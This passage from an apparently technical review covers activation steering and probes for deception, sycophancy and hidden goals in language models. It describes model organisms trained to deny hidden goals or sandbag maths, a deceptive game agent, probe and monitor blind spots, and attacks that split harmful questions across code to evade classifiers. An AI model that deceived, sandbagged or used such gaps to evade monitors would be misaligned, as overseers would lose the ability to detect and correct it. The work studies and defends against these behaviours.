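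Steering at all tokens also changes the stored states of the dishonest instruction, which the model attends to whenever it generates a new token. Steering at one layer can therefore affect a large part of the computation if it includes the prompt. Steering only the generated tokens leaves the instruction's stored states unchanged. The comparison isn't quite at equal strength, because steering at all tokens adds many more vectors. Two of the three methods also did best at the highest strength tested, so stronger steering of the generated tokens might have narrowed the gap.

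On MASK, the same honesty direction raised the score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to 81.2%. This score is probably not comparable with the one used for the Gaussian schedule, which showed a much smaller gain. The starting value is close to one minus the lie rate that Ren and colleagues found for this model, so replacing a lie with an evasion would raise the score. The fixed vector also lowered performance on three tests of general ability. The move-to-target method did too when it steered Llama for honesty, because many neutral tokens fell below its threshold.

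The second experiment used the game in *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), where four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one deadly. One agent knows which room is deadly, and it scores best by having a food room to itself. Casey and colleagues steered this agent, a Qwen3.6-27B model, at layer 32 of 64, using the move-to-target method and vectors from Herbster and colleagues. Over 49 games per setting, deceptive behaviour fell from 86% without steering to 67%, 35%, 4% and 0% as the steering strength increased. The steady decline suggests that the direction controls the behaviour. With 49 games, 0% is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

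The informed agent had a food room to itself in 80% of games without steering and 27% at the highest steering strength. We would expect most of that drop from an agent that shares its advantage, although Casey and colleagues can't rule out some loss of ability. In test replays, stronger steering also made the agent's private notes more repetitive.

### What would show that deferral matters

A vector added at an early layer can still offset a cue that arrives later, as in the invented example, so deferral is a weaker reason to steer at many layers than it may seem. Deferral matters more when researchers compute the vector than when they add it. A vector computed from an early layer leaves out information that arrives later, and this omission probably weakened Agarwal's entity steering. Separate vectors for each layer include that information once it has arrived.

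Using a separate vector at each layer also increases the total added, because each layer's difference of means includes what earlier layers have already written. Suppose the difference between honest and deceptive runs grows by 1 unit per layer, so that it is 1, 2, 3 and 4 units after the first four layers. If nothing fades, adding the full difference at each layer adds 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units, although the natural difference at the end is only 4. Li and colleagues added the full difference at every layer and doubled it. Adding only the new part at each layer, 1 unit at a time, would reproduce the natural difference, and information from later layers could still contribute.

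The current results allow at least four explanations for the advantage of many layers, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| More total strength | One layer does equally well when it receives the same total |
| Less disruption per layer | One layer with the same total produces more incoherent or evasive answers |
| Better coverage | Separate directions do better than one direction repeated at the same layers |
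| Deferral | Late directions help most on prompts whose cue arrives late |

Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model for the comparison because the work on the Gaussian schedule and the study of where lies form both used it. A researcher would first use patching to find the layer at which the pressure to lie reaches the answer position in each prompt, then sort the prompts into early and late groups. They would then steer at one layer, at several layers with the same direction, and at several layers with separate directions. All three conditions should add the same total amount of steering at the same token positions, and random directions should serve as a control. Because steering vectors can fade, the researcher should also measure how much of each shift remains near the output. They should score honest answers, evasions and lies separately.

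Even a clear advantage for separate directions would not establish deferral, since different layers may represent honesty in different ways. A better test would be to add a late layer's vector at an earlier layer, as proposed for Agarwal's entity steering. If layer 10's own vector failed on the late-cue prompts at any strength, but layer 20's vector corrected them when added at layer 10, the early vector would be missing something that the later one contains. A developer could then still steer at a single early layer, using a direction from a later one.

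## Probes: what one layer reveals about deception and other traits

A probe, unlike an added steering vector, depends on what is already present at the layer it reads. It misses a cue that has not yet arrived, as the layer-12 probe did in the invented example with two cues. It can also detect information that does not control the output. In SafeDepth, the layer-16 harm probe flagged a request that the model still answered with layer 20 skipped.

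A probe that reads a later layer or more tokens can find information it would otherwise miss. A monitor can still use information that the model does not use, but that information is a poor guide to where to steer.

### The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering

Developers often train a probe at every layer and steer at the layer where the probe is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this rule on three models that accept text, audio and images. At each layer, they measured how well a linear probe identified an emotion such as joy, and how much steering with a difference-of-means vector for that emotion changed the emotion of the model's text. The table gives the depth of the best layers as a fraction of the way to the last layer.

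| Model | Layers | Best for probing (depth) | Best for steering (depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) |

The best steering layers lie between 0.48 and 0.74 of a model's depth, while the best probing layers range from 0.29 to the last layer. Wang and colleagues call the steering range an architectural invariant, but three models are too few to establish that. Three layers picked at random would fall within a range this narrow about one time in six.

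They also report that steering in the middle-to-late range is about 26 times as strong as steering at the best probing layer. That figure compares steering four layers in Qwen, which raised a classifier's joy score by 0.55, with steering layer 27 alone, which raised it by 0.02. Steering layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much as layer 27, though the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so no later layer can process a vector added there. In MiniCPM, steering four layers raised the joy score by only 0.02.

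The gap between the two peaks also depends on small differences in accuracy. In Qwen, the probe had already reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering. Choosing the earliest layer where the probe came within 5% of its peak accuracy would have identified the best layer to steer.

### Probe accuracy is nearly flat from three-eighths of the depth

A larger sweep suggests that the "best" layer for probing is often only slightly better than many others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared probes at ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The probes read the last token of a text to detect whether an answer was true, whether a review was positive, or whether the model could answer a question. From three-eighths of the depth upward, AUROC varied across depths by at most 0.04 for any model and concept.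 The table shows part of the sweep for Llama, which has 32 layers.

| Layer | Truth: AUROC | Truth: steering effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.02 | 0.915 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.46 | 0.971 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.33 | 0.980 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 0.19 | 0.977 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.07 | 0.970 | 1.10 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.01 | 0.964 | 1.14 |

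The truth effect is the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one, and the sentiment effect is the change in its preference for positive over negative words. The two scales are not comparable, and the limit on disturbing unrelated text differed by layer, so the columns show the general trend better than exact ratios.

At layer 28, a probe can still tell true answers from false ones, but steering with a truth vector there barely changes which answer the model prefers. Sentiment steering remains strong at the same layer. A sentiment vector may directly favour positive words, whereas a truth vector probably needs later layers to turn it into a preference for a particular answer. This is evidence against using the same range of layers to steer every concept.

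In every model, the 95% interval at the layer Sadeghi and Becker chose in advance, about 44% of the way up, overlaps the interval at the best layer. Overlap alone does not prove that the layers are equally good, since the probes were tested on the same examples at each layer. But the largest difference was 0.006, and a different layer could easily score best on a new sample.

The choice of tokens had a larger effect. For truthfulness, scoring every answer token and keeping the highest score lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 compared with scoring only the last token. Part of this drop may occur because the direction was computed at the last token and fits some other tokens poorly.

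Reading and steering can also differ within one layer, because they favour different directions. Sadeghi and Becker varied the direction between a probe and a difference of means by changing λ in

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

This is the earlier formula for probe weights with the term λI added, where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference of means. At the main layer, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering along a near-optimal probe direction had only 21–64% of the effect of steering along the difference of means, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. So if steering has a weak effect at the best probing layer, the problem may be the direction rather than the layer.

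### Deception in Llama-3.1-8B

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested both probing and steering for deception in Llama-3.1-8B. They took 306 true statements, cut off the last five words, and placed each after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The probe read only the unfinished statement, which was identical in both versions. Difference-of-means probes had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20. They chose layer 12, the earliest with a perfect score. The best block of five layers for steering was 11 to 15.

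The start of this plateau fits the ablations by Huan and colleagues, which found that the same model's template tokens take in information from an instruction to lie at layers 11 and 12. The two studies examined different tokens, so the match is only suggestive. The reading and steering layers also overlap partly because of the selection rule. A rule that took the latest near-perfect layer would have chosen layer 20.

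Bajwa and Poesio repeated the procedure for high-stakes situations, where a mistake would have serious consequences, and for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false claim.

| Trait | Layer for reading | Layers for steering | Best AUROC on similar data | Best AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.706 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 | 0.996 | 0.774 |
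| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 | 0.976 | 0.879 |

For high stakes and sycophancy, the best steering block ends nine or ten layers before the best reading layer. This gap would make sense if steering changes inputs that later layers combine into the trait. However, Bajwa and Poesio chose the steering layers by whether the vector changed the model's answer about whether a transcript showed the trait, not by its effect on the model's own behaviour.

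The deception vector influences how the model describes deception much more than whether it deceives. On the type of data used for training, the vector at twice its standard strength moved the model's verdict by 1.53 times the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. When the model wrote its own replies to new prompts, a judge's deception score on a ten-point scale changed by at most 1.4 points from a baseline of 2.1 in one test, and by at most 1.3 points from a baseline of 6.7 in the other.

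### Outside the training data

On new deception data, the probe reached 0.992 in the AI Liar test, but the best probe scored only 0.706 in the Roleplaying test. The difference may reflect what the probe learned. In AI Liar, the answers are again identical and only the situation described in the system prompt differs, so a probe can do well by detecting that the context calls for deception, even if it cannot recognise a lie. In Roleplaying, the situation is the same and the answers differ, so the probe has to distinguish a lie from an honest answer.

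The training design comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others at Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Bajwa and Poesio report that this team's probe at layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.964 on Roleplaying. They suggest that the larger model represents truth more clearly. The choice of layer may also contribute, because Bajwa and Poesio read Roleplaying only at layer 12, which they had chosen on data where the instruction alone separates the classes. Comparing an answer with the truth may take more layers, and testing probes across layers on Roleplaying would check this.

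More varied training data seems to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. About half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know is false, typically because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation. The researchers tested the probes on eight versions of a Qwen model that had been trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. These lies can't be detected from the text alone, since the same denial can be true for one version and false for another. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions. Their median was 0.908, about the same as the 0.913 obtained by comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied.

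The probe performed worst on a version trained to do badly at maths on purpose, with an AUROC of 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Another version promoted a fictional cloud company only to business customers. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to customers on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, a probe at any layer would miss a goal that the current context does not activate.

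### When post-training changes how the model uses information

A probe's score can stay the same while the model's answers change. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which were trained further as assistants. The comparison uses d′, the distance between two classes in standard deviations. Zero is chance, and a negative value means the scores tend to rank the classes in reverse.

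One test asked models whether negated statements were true, such as a statement that a city is not in a given country. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, two open models with 32 layers, probes at the answer position distinguished true from false statements perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning on example dialogues. Fine-tuning raised the score for the models' own answers from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest measurable value, in Apertus. Before fine-tuning, then, the truth was already readable at the position that produces the answer, but OLMo 2's answers reflected it only weakly and Apertus's tended to contradict it.

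Laubrock then copied states between the base and fine-tuned versions of each model. At layer 16, inserting the fine-tuned model's states at the tokens after the statement gave the base model the full improvement. Inserting them at the statement itself gave no improvement in Apertus and only part of it in OLMo 2. In this case, post-training mainly changed how the model used the statement at later positions.

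However, at a lower layer of OLMo 2 (layer 12), the statement's own states accounted for 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had also changed how the model represents negation. In Apertus, they accounted for at most 23%.

Post-training had the opposite effect when the models classified German texts as written by a person or an AI, lowering the d′ of their answers by 0.34 on average. From layer 14 onward, the tokens after the text again carried the difference in both OLMo 2 and Apertus, although the states at the text's tokens carried part of it in the lower layers of Apertus. Probes detected authorship well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, but a classifier based on word frequencies reached 1.73. A probe's success can therefore reflect patterns in the wording and does not show that the model represents whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

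Laubrock trained a probe on one version of a model and applied it to the other. At the text's own tokens, the probe lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average. At the last token of the prompt, it lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the top third of the layers. Developers who use a late probe at the answer position as a monitor may therefore need to retrain it after each model update. An early probe on the user's text may keep working, but its stable score would not show that the model still behaves as before.

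### Reading several layers at once

A multi-layer probe can join the states from several layers and learn weights for all of them:

score = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + b

where each h is the state at one layer. Such a probe could catch information that arrives at different depths, but it can also improve without any late information. Suppose that two layers each separate harmful from harmless text by 1 unit, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Either layer alone gives a d′ of 1. Adding their scores doubles the separation but raises the noise only to √2, so d′ rises to 1.41. Neighbouring layers share much of their noise, so the real gain would be smaller.

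Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, a probe on all layers let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. Probes on fewer layers always did worse.

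This result and the flat curves that Sadeghi and Becker found can both hold, because small differences in AUROC can matter a great deal when false alarms must be rare. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.96 corresponds to catching 27% of positives at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and an AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to catching 43%.

The comparison does not show that the gain comes from late-arriving information, because the larger probe's extra weights or the noise reduction from averaging over layers could also explain it. To separate these effects, Anthropic could use patching to find the layer at which evidence of harm reaches the tokens the probe reads, then compare cases where it arrives early with cases where it arrives late. If late arrival explains the gain, adding later layers to an early probe should help mainly with the late cases,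 and a probe on a single later layer might do nearly as well.

*Telling FIBS* leaves the same question open, because all four of its probe designs use six layers. Two designs that combine information across layers and many tokens detected hidden sabotage by Kimi K3 with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for averaging separate linear probes that read only the last token. The extra tokens could account for the whole difference, and on the other larger models all four designs scored within 0.05 of one another.

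### One layer in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, tests probes that detect requests for help with cyber attacks. Every probe reads the same middle layer, and the designs differ mainly in how they combine scores across the prompt, so the results show how much a probe can improve without reading more layers. Some test prompts had around a million tokens. The findings informed monitors that Google has deployed.

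| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

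An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The weighted error covers all the tests and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Averaging scores across tokens dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt, while taking the highest score gives harmless text many chances to cross the threshold. Reading 10-token windows largely avoided both problems. Training on long prompts did slightly better but took 22 times the resources.

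The windowed probe still missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best system used the probe first and sent a prompt to Flash when the probe was uncertain, which happened for roughly 8% of prompts. This system had a lower error than either detector alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash.

Reading all layers also takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it takes about 377,000 operations per token in a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, their probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the combined system refused 0.05%. It used about one-eighth of the compute of an earlier two-stage system without a probe. Attackers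 found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier system. These counts are too small to show that the new system is safer.

For agents, false alarms also add up over a task. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the best probe in *Telling FIBS* caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's sabotage steps than a text monitor did. But at that rate, an honest 50-step task would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Errors within a task are probably related, which would lower that figure. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test data, so the false-alarm rate in use could differ from 1%.

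### Evidence that arrives in later tokens

The clearest late-arriving evidence in these monitoring systems appears in later tokens. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter a harmful question across pieces of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it. Such a request often can't be detected until the model starts writing. The researchers replaced separate checks on the prompt and the answer with one text classifier that reads both together as the answer appears. The rate of serious weaknesses fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000, though two is a very small count. A probe that reads only the prompt would probably miss such attacks at every layer if the model does not reassemble the question until it writes.

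A monitor can also add tokens. After each step by an agent, Hollinsworth and colleagues appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". At these extra tokens, the model can gather evidence from the whole transcript for the probe to read. On the larger Qwen models, a similar question improved every probe when the models gave false answers about politically sensitive topics. Comparing the two answers also cancels any bias from the rest of the transcript, so the gain may not come from the extra processing. Replacing the question with neutral text of the same length would show whether extra tokens alone help, as meaningless dots did for DeepSeek V3.

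## Methods for choosing where to steer

Researchers who edited facts in language models used to look first for the layer that stored the fact. Two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, rewrite MLP weights in early layers chosen from causal tracing results. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer gives the answer, then restores the original state at one site at a time to see which site makes the model give the answer again.

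*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and others, compared the layers that causal tracing picks out with the layers where edits work best. The tracing results did not help in choosing which MLP layer to edit, and a fact could be changed by editing layers other than those where the model seemed to store it. Tracing is used to find information already in the model, whereas an edit adds new information that only has to reach the output. A steering vector also adds new information, as in the invented example with two cues.

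It is also unsafe to infer where a behaviour is localised from where an edit works. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* warns that a successful edit at one site doesn't show that the site is necessary or the best one to edit. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* searches for the best possible edit at a given location, and describes a case where the evidence from editing looks strong but the behaviour clearly isn't localised there. Patching can therefore help a developer decide where to remove a cue, but the developer needs a separate test to find the best layer for adding a vector.

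### Sweeps and cheaper scores

The most direct method is to steer at each layer in turn and compare the results. The best layer depends on what the developer wants to maximise. McKenzie and colleagues took their features from layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B but steered at layer 33, because the model's self-corrections were easier to interpret there. They suspect that steering earlier leaves more computation in later layers to correct the disturbance. A developer who wants the steering to last might avoid layer 33 for the same reason.

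Sweeps take the most work for free text, because a person or another model has to judge every response. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues address this in *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis* by using contrastive pairs of texts and a causal method related to patching to choose sites.

Other selectors need no steered runs at all. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, reuse the activations that a researcher has already collected to build the steering vector. They give each layer the score D + C. C is the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference within each pair of examples. D measures how well the vector separates the two classes:

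D = variance between classes / (variance between classes + variance within classes)

Suppose honest and deceptive examples average 3 and 1 along the vector, with a variance of 1 within each class. Each average lies 1 unit from the midpoint, so the variance between classes is also 1 and D is 0.5. If the variance within each class rose to 3, D would fall to 0.25.

In *Predictable Steering*, Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues report that d′, the distance between the classes in standard deviations, reliably identifies the best layer when they measure it along the steering direction. For two classes of equal size and variance, D equals d′² / (d′² + 4), so D and d′ rank the layers in the same order.

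*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much the pairs differ from one another. It rescales the activations, subtracts the negative example from the positive one in each pair, and treats each difference as a point. The layer's score is the length of the shortest network of lines that joins all the points. If every pair differed in the same way, the layer would score zero, even though one steering vector would fit every pair perfectly. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the score can rise while D falls, but they don't prove that a wider spread makes steering work better, so the case for the method rests on its empirical results.

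The method was tested on six personality traits, using yes-or-no questions. The table gives the average probability of the answer that matches the trait with steering at one layer. All the models are chat versions from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | D alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
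| Llama, 8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen, 3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 61.1% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen, 7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Qwen, 32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.2% |

Neither LayerNavigator nor TopoSteer beat a random layer by more than 3.4 points in any model. D alone beat a random layer in only two of the five models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that d′ is a reliable guide.

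A second version of TopoSteer, which scales every difference to length 1, did much better on the small Qwen model. It reached 71.8% with one layer and 79.7% with three, compared with 66.2% for LayerNavigator with three. For one trait it chose layers 33 to 35, at the top of the model, while LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23. Across 15 combinations of model and number of layers, the scaled version beat LayerNavigator in ten and the standard version in seven. A developer would need steered runs to know which version to use, although the method was supposed to make such runs unnecessary.

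These scores can also change when someone rewords the examples. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, replaced words or characters in the examples while roughly preserving their meaning, then ran LayerNavigator again. For difference-of-means vectors in Qwen3-14B, LayerNavigator's choice went from one or two layers away from the best layer on three traits to about 9, 15 and 17 layers away. They picked rewordings that made steering fail, so ordinary variation would probably have a smaller effect. Even with the original wording, LayerNavigator's choice was 23 layers from the best one for one trait in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Distance in layers can overstate the harm, though, because a distant layer may steer almost as well.

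### Following an instruction through the layers

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, developed the selection method most closely related to deferral. They take a response that a model wrote under an instruction, such as to flatter the user, and run the model on it with and without that instruction. The difference between the two states at a layer is the instruction's accumulated effect up to that layer. To isolate what each layer contributes, they feed the layer the instructed states from the layer below, but replace the states at the instruction's tokens with uninstructed ones.

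Heyman and Vandeputte state that steering at one layer can fully reproduce the effect of a prompt only if the prompt adds no further effect at later layers. For example, a vector that copies an instruction's accumulated effect at layer 12 leaves out anything the instruction adds at layer 20.

They found that the last layer with a large contribution, or the layer just after it, matched the layer from an earlier steering sweep in eight of nine combinations of model and trait. The match is less impressive than it sounds because at most six of the nine layers can come from that sweep. They note that the sweep did not include one of the three models, for which they used layer 16. They also noticed the pattern after the fact and don't define how large a contribution has to be. Still, the method takes little compute and gives a clear prediction that others can test on refusal and honesty.

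Their comparison of steering at one layer with steering at all layers is more informative. They trained vectors to imitate prompts for three traits (malice, sycophancy and making things up) and used a small probe to set the strength at each token. They then adjusted the overall strength until responses reached a given coherence score, and scored how strongly each trait appeared from 0 to 100.

| Model | One layer, coherence 80 | All layers, coherence 80 | One layer, coherence of prompting | All layers, coherence of prompting |
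|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.1 | 98.6 | 66.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.8 | 99.2 | 74.7 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 96.8 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering at one layer works almost as well as steering at all layers when coherence can fall to 80, but much worse when responses must be as coherent as prompted ones. Steering at one layer can therefore produce the trait, but it disrupts the text more. This supports disruption, alongside deferral, as an explanation for why steering at many layers works better. The all-layer version also has many more trained parameters, which could account for part of the gap.

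Steering all layers can produce less coherent text than steering one. Heyman and Vandeputte trained steering vectors to make the desired responses more likely and tested them on formatting instructions. In Gemma-2-9B, steering all layers instead of one raised accuracy from 66.1% to 71.9% but lowered coherence from 95.5 to 82.3. In Mistral-7B, steering one layer gave slightly better accuracy and coherence.

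### A different layer for each input

All of these selectors choose one site for a behaviour and use it for every input. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether the best layer differs between inputs. It used 13 datasets about personality and AI risk, each with 1,000 A/B questions in which one answer matches the target behaviour. The main experiments covered Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers).

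They added a steering vector at the last token and measured the model's preference:

preference = log p(matching answer) − log p(other answer)

They repeated this at seven strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5, in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. Its slope is the input's steerability. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope is

steerability = Σ(α × preference) / 7

where 7 is the sum of the squared strengths. A steerability of 1.26 means that each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the matching answer by e^1.26, or about 3.5. Steerability can be high even if the answer never changes, for example when the model was already nearly certain. An input can also get a positive slope purely because steering against the behaviour works.

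For each dataset, Gadgil and colleagues found the fixed layer with the highest average steerability, then found the best layer for each question. Using each question's best layer instead of the fixed layer raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. The best layer was an average of 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

In practice, a developer has to choose the layer before seeing how the model responds. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from an OpenAI embedding model's numerical summary of the prompt's meaning. They used 40% of each dataset for training, 10% for tuning and 50% for testing. The table gives the average steerability on the test questions. The last two rows show results for a method that also computes a new steering vector for each input.

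| Model and vector | Fixed layer | Predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, difference of means | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% |
| Qwen, difference of means | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% |
| Llama, new vector for each input | 2.098 | 2.363 | 13% |
| Qwen, new vector for each input | 1.888 | 2.071 | 10% |

With difference-of-means vectors, the predictor achieved about a third of the possible gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. Adapting the vector to the input helped more than adapting the layer, raising steerability at a fixed layer by 67% in Llama and 26% in Qwen.

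The predictor also worked when the researchers added text to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, although its training data included no such prompts. With difference-of-means vectors, the gains over a fixed layer ranged from 12% to 47%. Predicted layers again did better in a later test on Qwen3-32B.

Results on full written answers are closer to safety work but less clear. On a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, the predictor raised Llama's average steerability from −0.045 to 0.857. However, the share of test inputs with a positive slope rose only from 48% to 56%, so steering towards safety still failed or backfired on the other 44%. On a truthfulness dataset, average steerability rose from 0.715 to 0.830, but the paper reports these same two truthfulness averages for both models, which may be a copying error. GPT-5.5 rated the fluency and coherence of answers steered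 at the predicted layers above 4.5 out of 5.

### Why 55% and 86% are upper limits

The gains of 55% and 86% come from choosing the best layer for each question and then reporting the same score used to choose it. Some layers will score high on a question because of quirks in its wording, and taking the maximum favours those scores.

Suppose all 32 layers are equally good for every question, with a true steerability of 1.26, and that quirks move each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.33. The highest of 32 independent, normally distributed scores lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above their mean. The best layer would then appear to score

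1.26 + 2.07 × 0.33 ≈ 1.94

which is 54% higher, even though choosing a layer for each question would have no real benefit. Scores at neighbouring layers are related, so the inflation in a real model would be smaller. The predictor's success on test questions also shows that some of the variation is real. To measure the inflation, a researcher could choose the layer with one wording of a question and score it with another.

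If deferral matters, we would expect real variation between inputs in the best layer to steer, since cues that arrive at different depths may need steering at different layers. But the variation could have other causes. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the relevant concepts differ, so that positive sentiment in a film review involves acting, while in a restaurant review it involves flavour. They also construct a tiny artificial model where the best layer depends on the input token. This model has only one token position, so its variation can't come from a cue that stays at another token until a later layer.

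The answer format could also make the best steering layer vary. If the vector at one layer slightly favours the letter A and the vector at another favours B, the best layer will depend on which letter matches the behaviour. To test for deferral, a researcher would need to use activation patching on each prompt to find the layer where its cue reaches the answer position, then check whether that layer predicts the best steering layer.

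### Choosing several layers for each input

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) steered up to five layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B on yes-or-no questions about six traits. For each question, they tried all 4,960 sets of three layers to find the one that most increased the probability of the matching answer. Testing each layer alone and taking the best three came within 2.6 percentage points of this search in every case. They also found that answer format matters a great deal.

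Both methods require the matching answer. For practical use, Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a ranker to choose layers from the prompt and a separate classifier to predict whether the matching answer is "Yes" or "No". They compared the ranker with a much simpler rule that uses one fixed set of three layers when the classifier predicts "Yes" and another when it predicts "No". The table shows their results averaged over the six traits, for questions where the model assigned the matching answer a probability below 99% before steering.

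| How the three layers were chosen | Gain in Llama | Gain in Aya |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, same layers for every question | 20.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Best fixed set on the training questions | 25.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Two fixed sets, one for each predicted answer | 30.1 points | 20.8 points |
| Ranker, separate layers for each question | 30.3 points | 15.3 points |
| Full search that knows the matching answer | 32.5 points | 21.7 points |

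Two fixed sets achieve more than 90% of the gain from the full search in both models, so most of the useful variation between inputs depends on whether the answer is "Yes" or "No". This distinction has no obvious connection with when a cue arrives. Safety requests have no such answer format, so the benefit may not carry over to them. The Aya results are also uncertain because some traits had as few as 8 such questions.

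Nelwan and Wicaksono argue that some variation remains, because each question's own layers worked better than layers from another question with the same answer. But the search picks the highest-scoring set of layers for each question, so a set from another question could not have scored higher. Only the size of the difference is informative, and choosing the maximum inflates it.

Adding layers can do harm. With the three layers that worked best individually, the probability of the matching answer for one Llama trait rose from 81.7% to 89.2% with one layer, then fell to 88.7% with two and 73.6% with three. The likely cause is excess strength, since the vectors in the middle layers point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.65 in Llama. If K vectors have length s and an average cosine c, their sum has length

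s × √(K + K(K − 1)c)

Three steering vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length √(3 + 6 × 0.65) ≈ 2.6 if their pairwise cosine similarities average 0.65. Nelwan and Wicaksono also tested a schedule that divides the strength at each layer by √K, where K is the number of steered layers. With three layers, the combined length is still about 1.5. Each vector would need a strength of about 0.38 to match steering at a single layer with strength 1.

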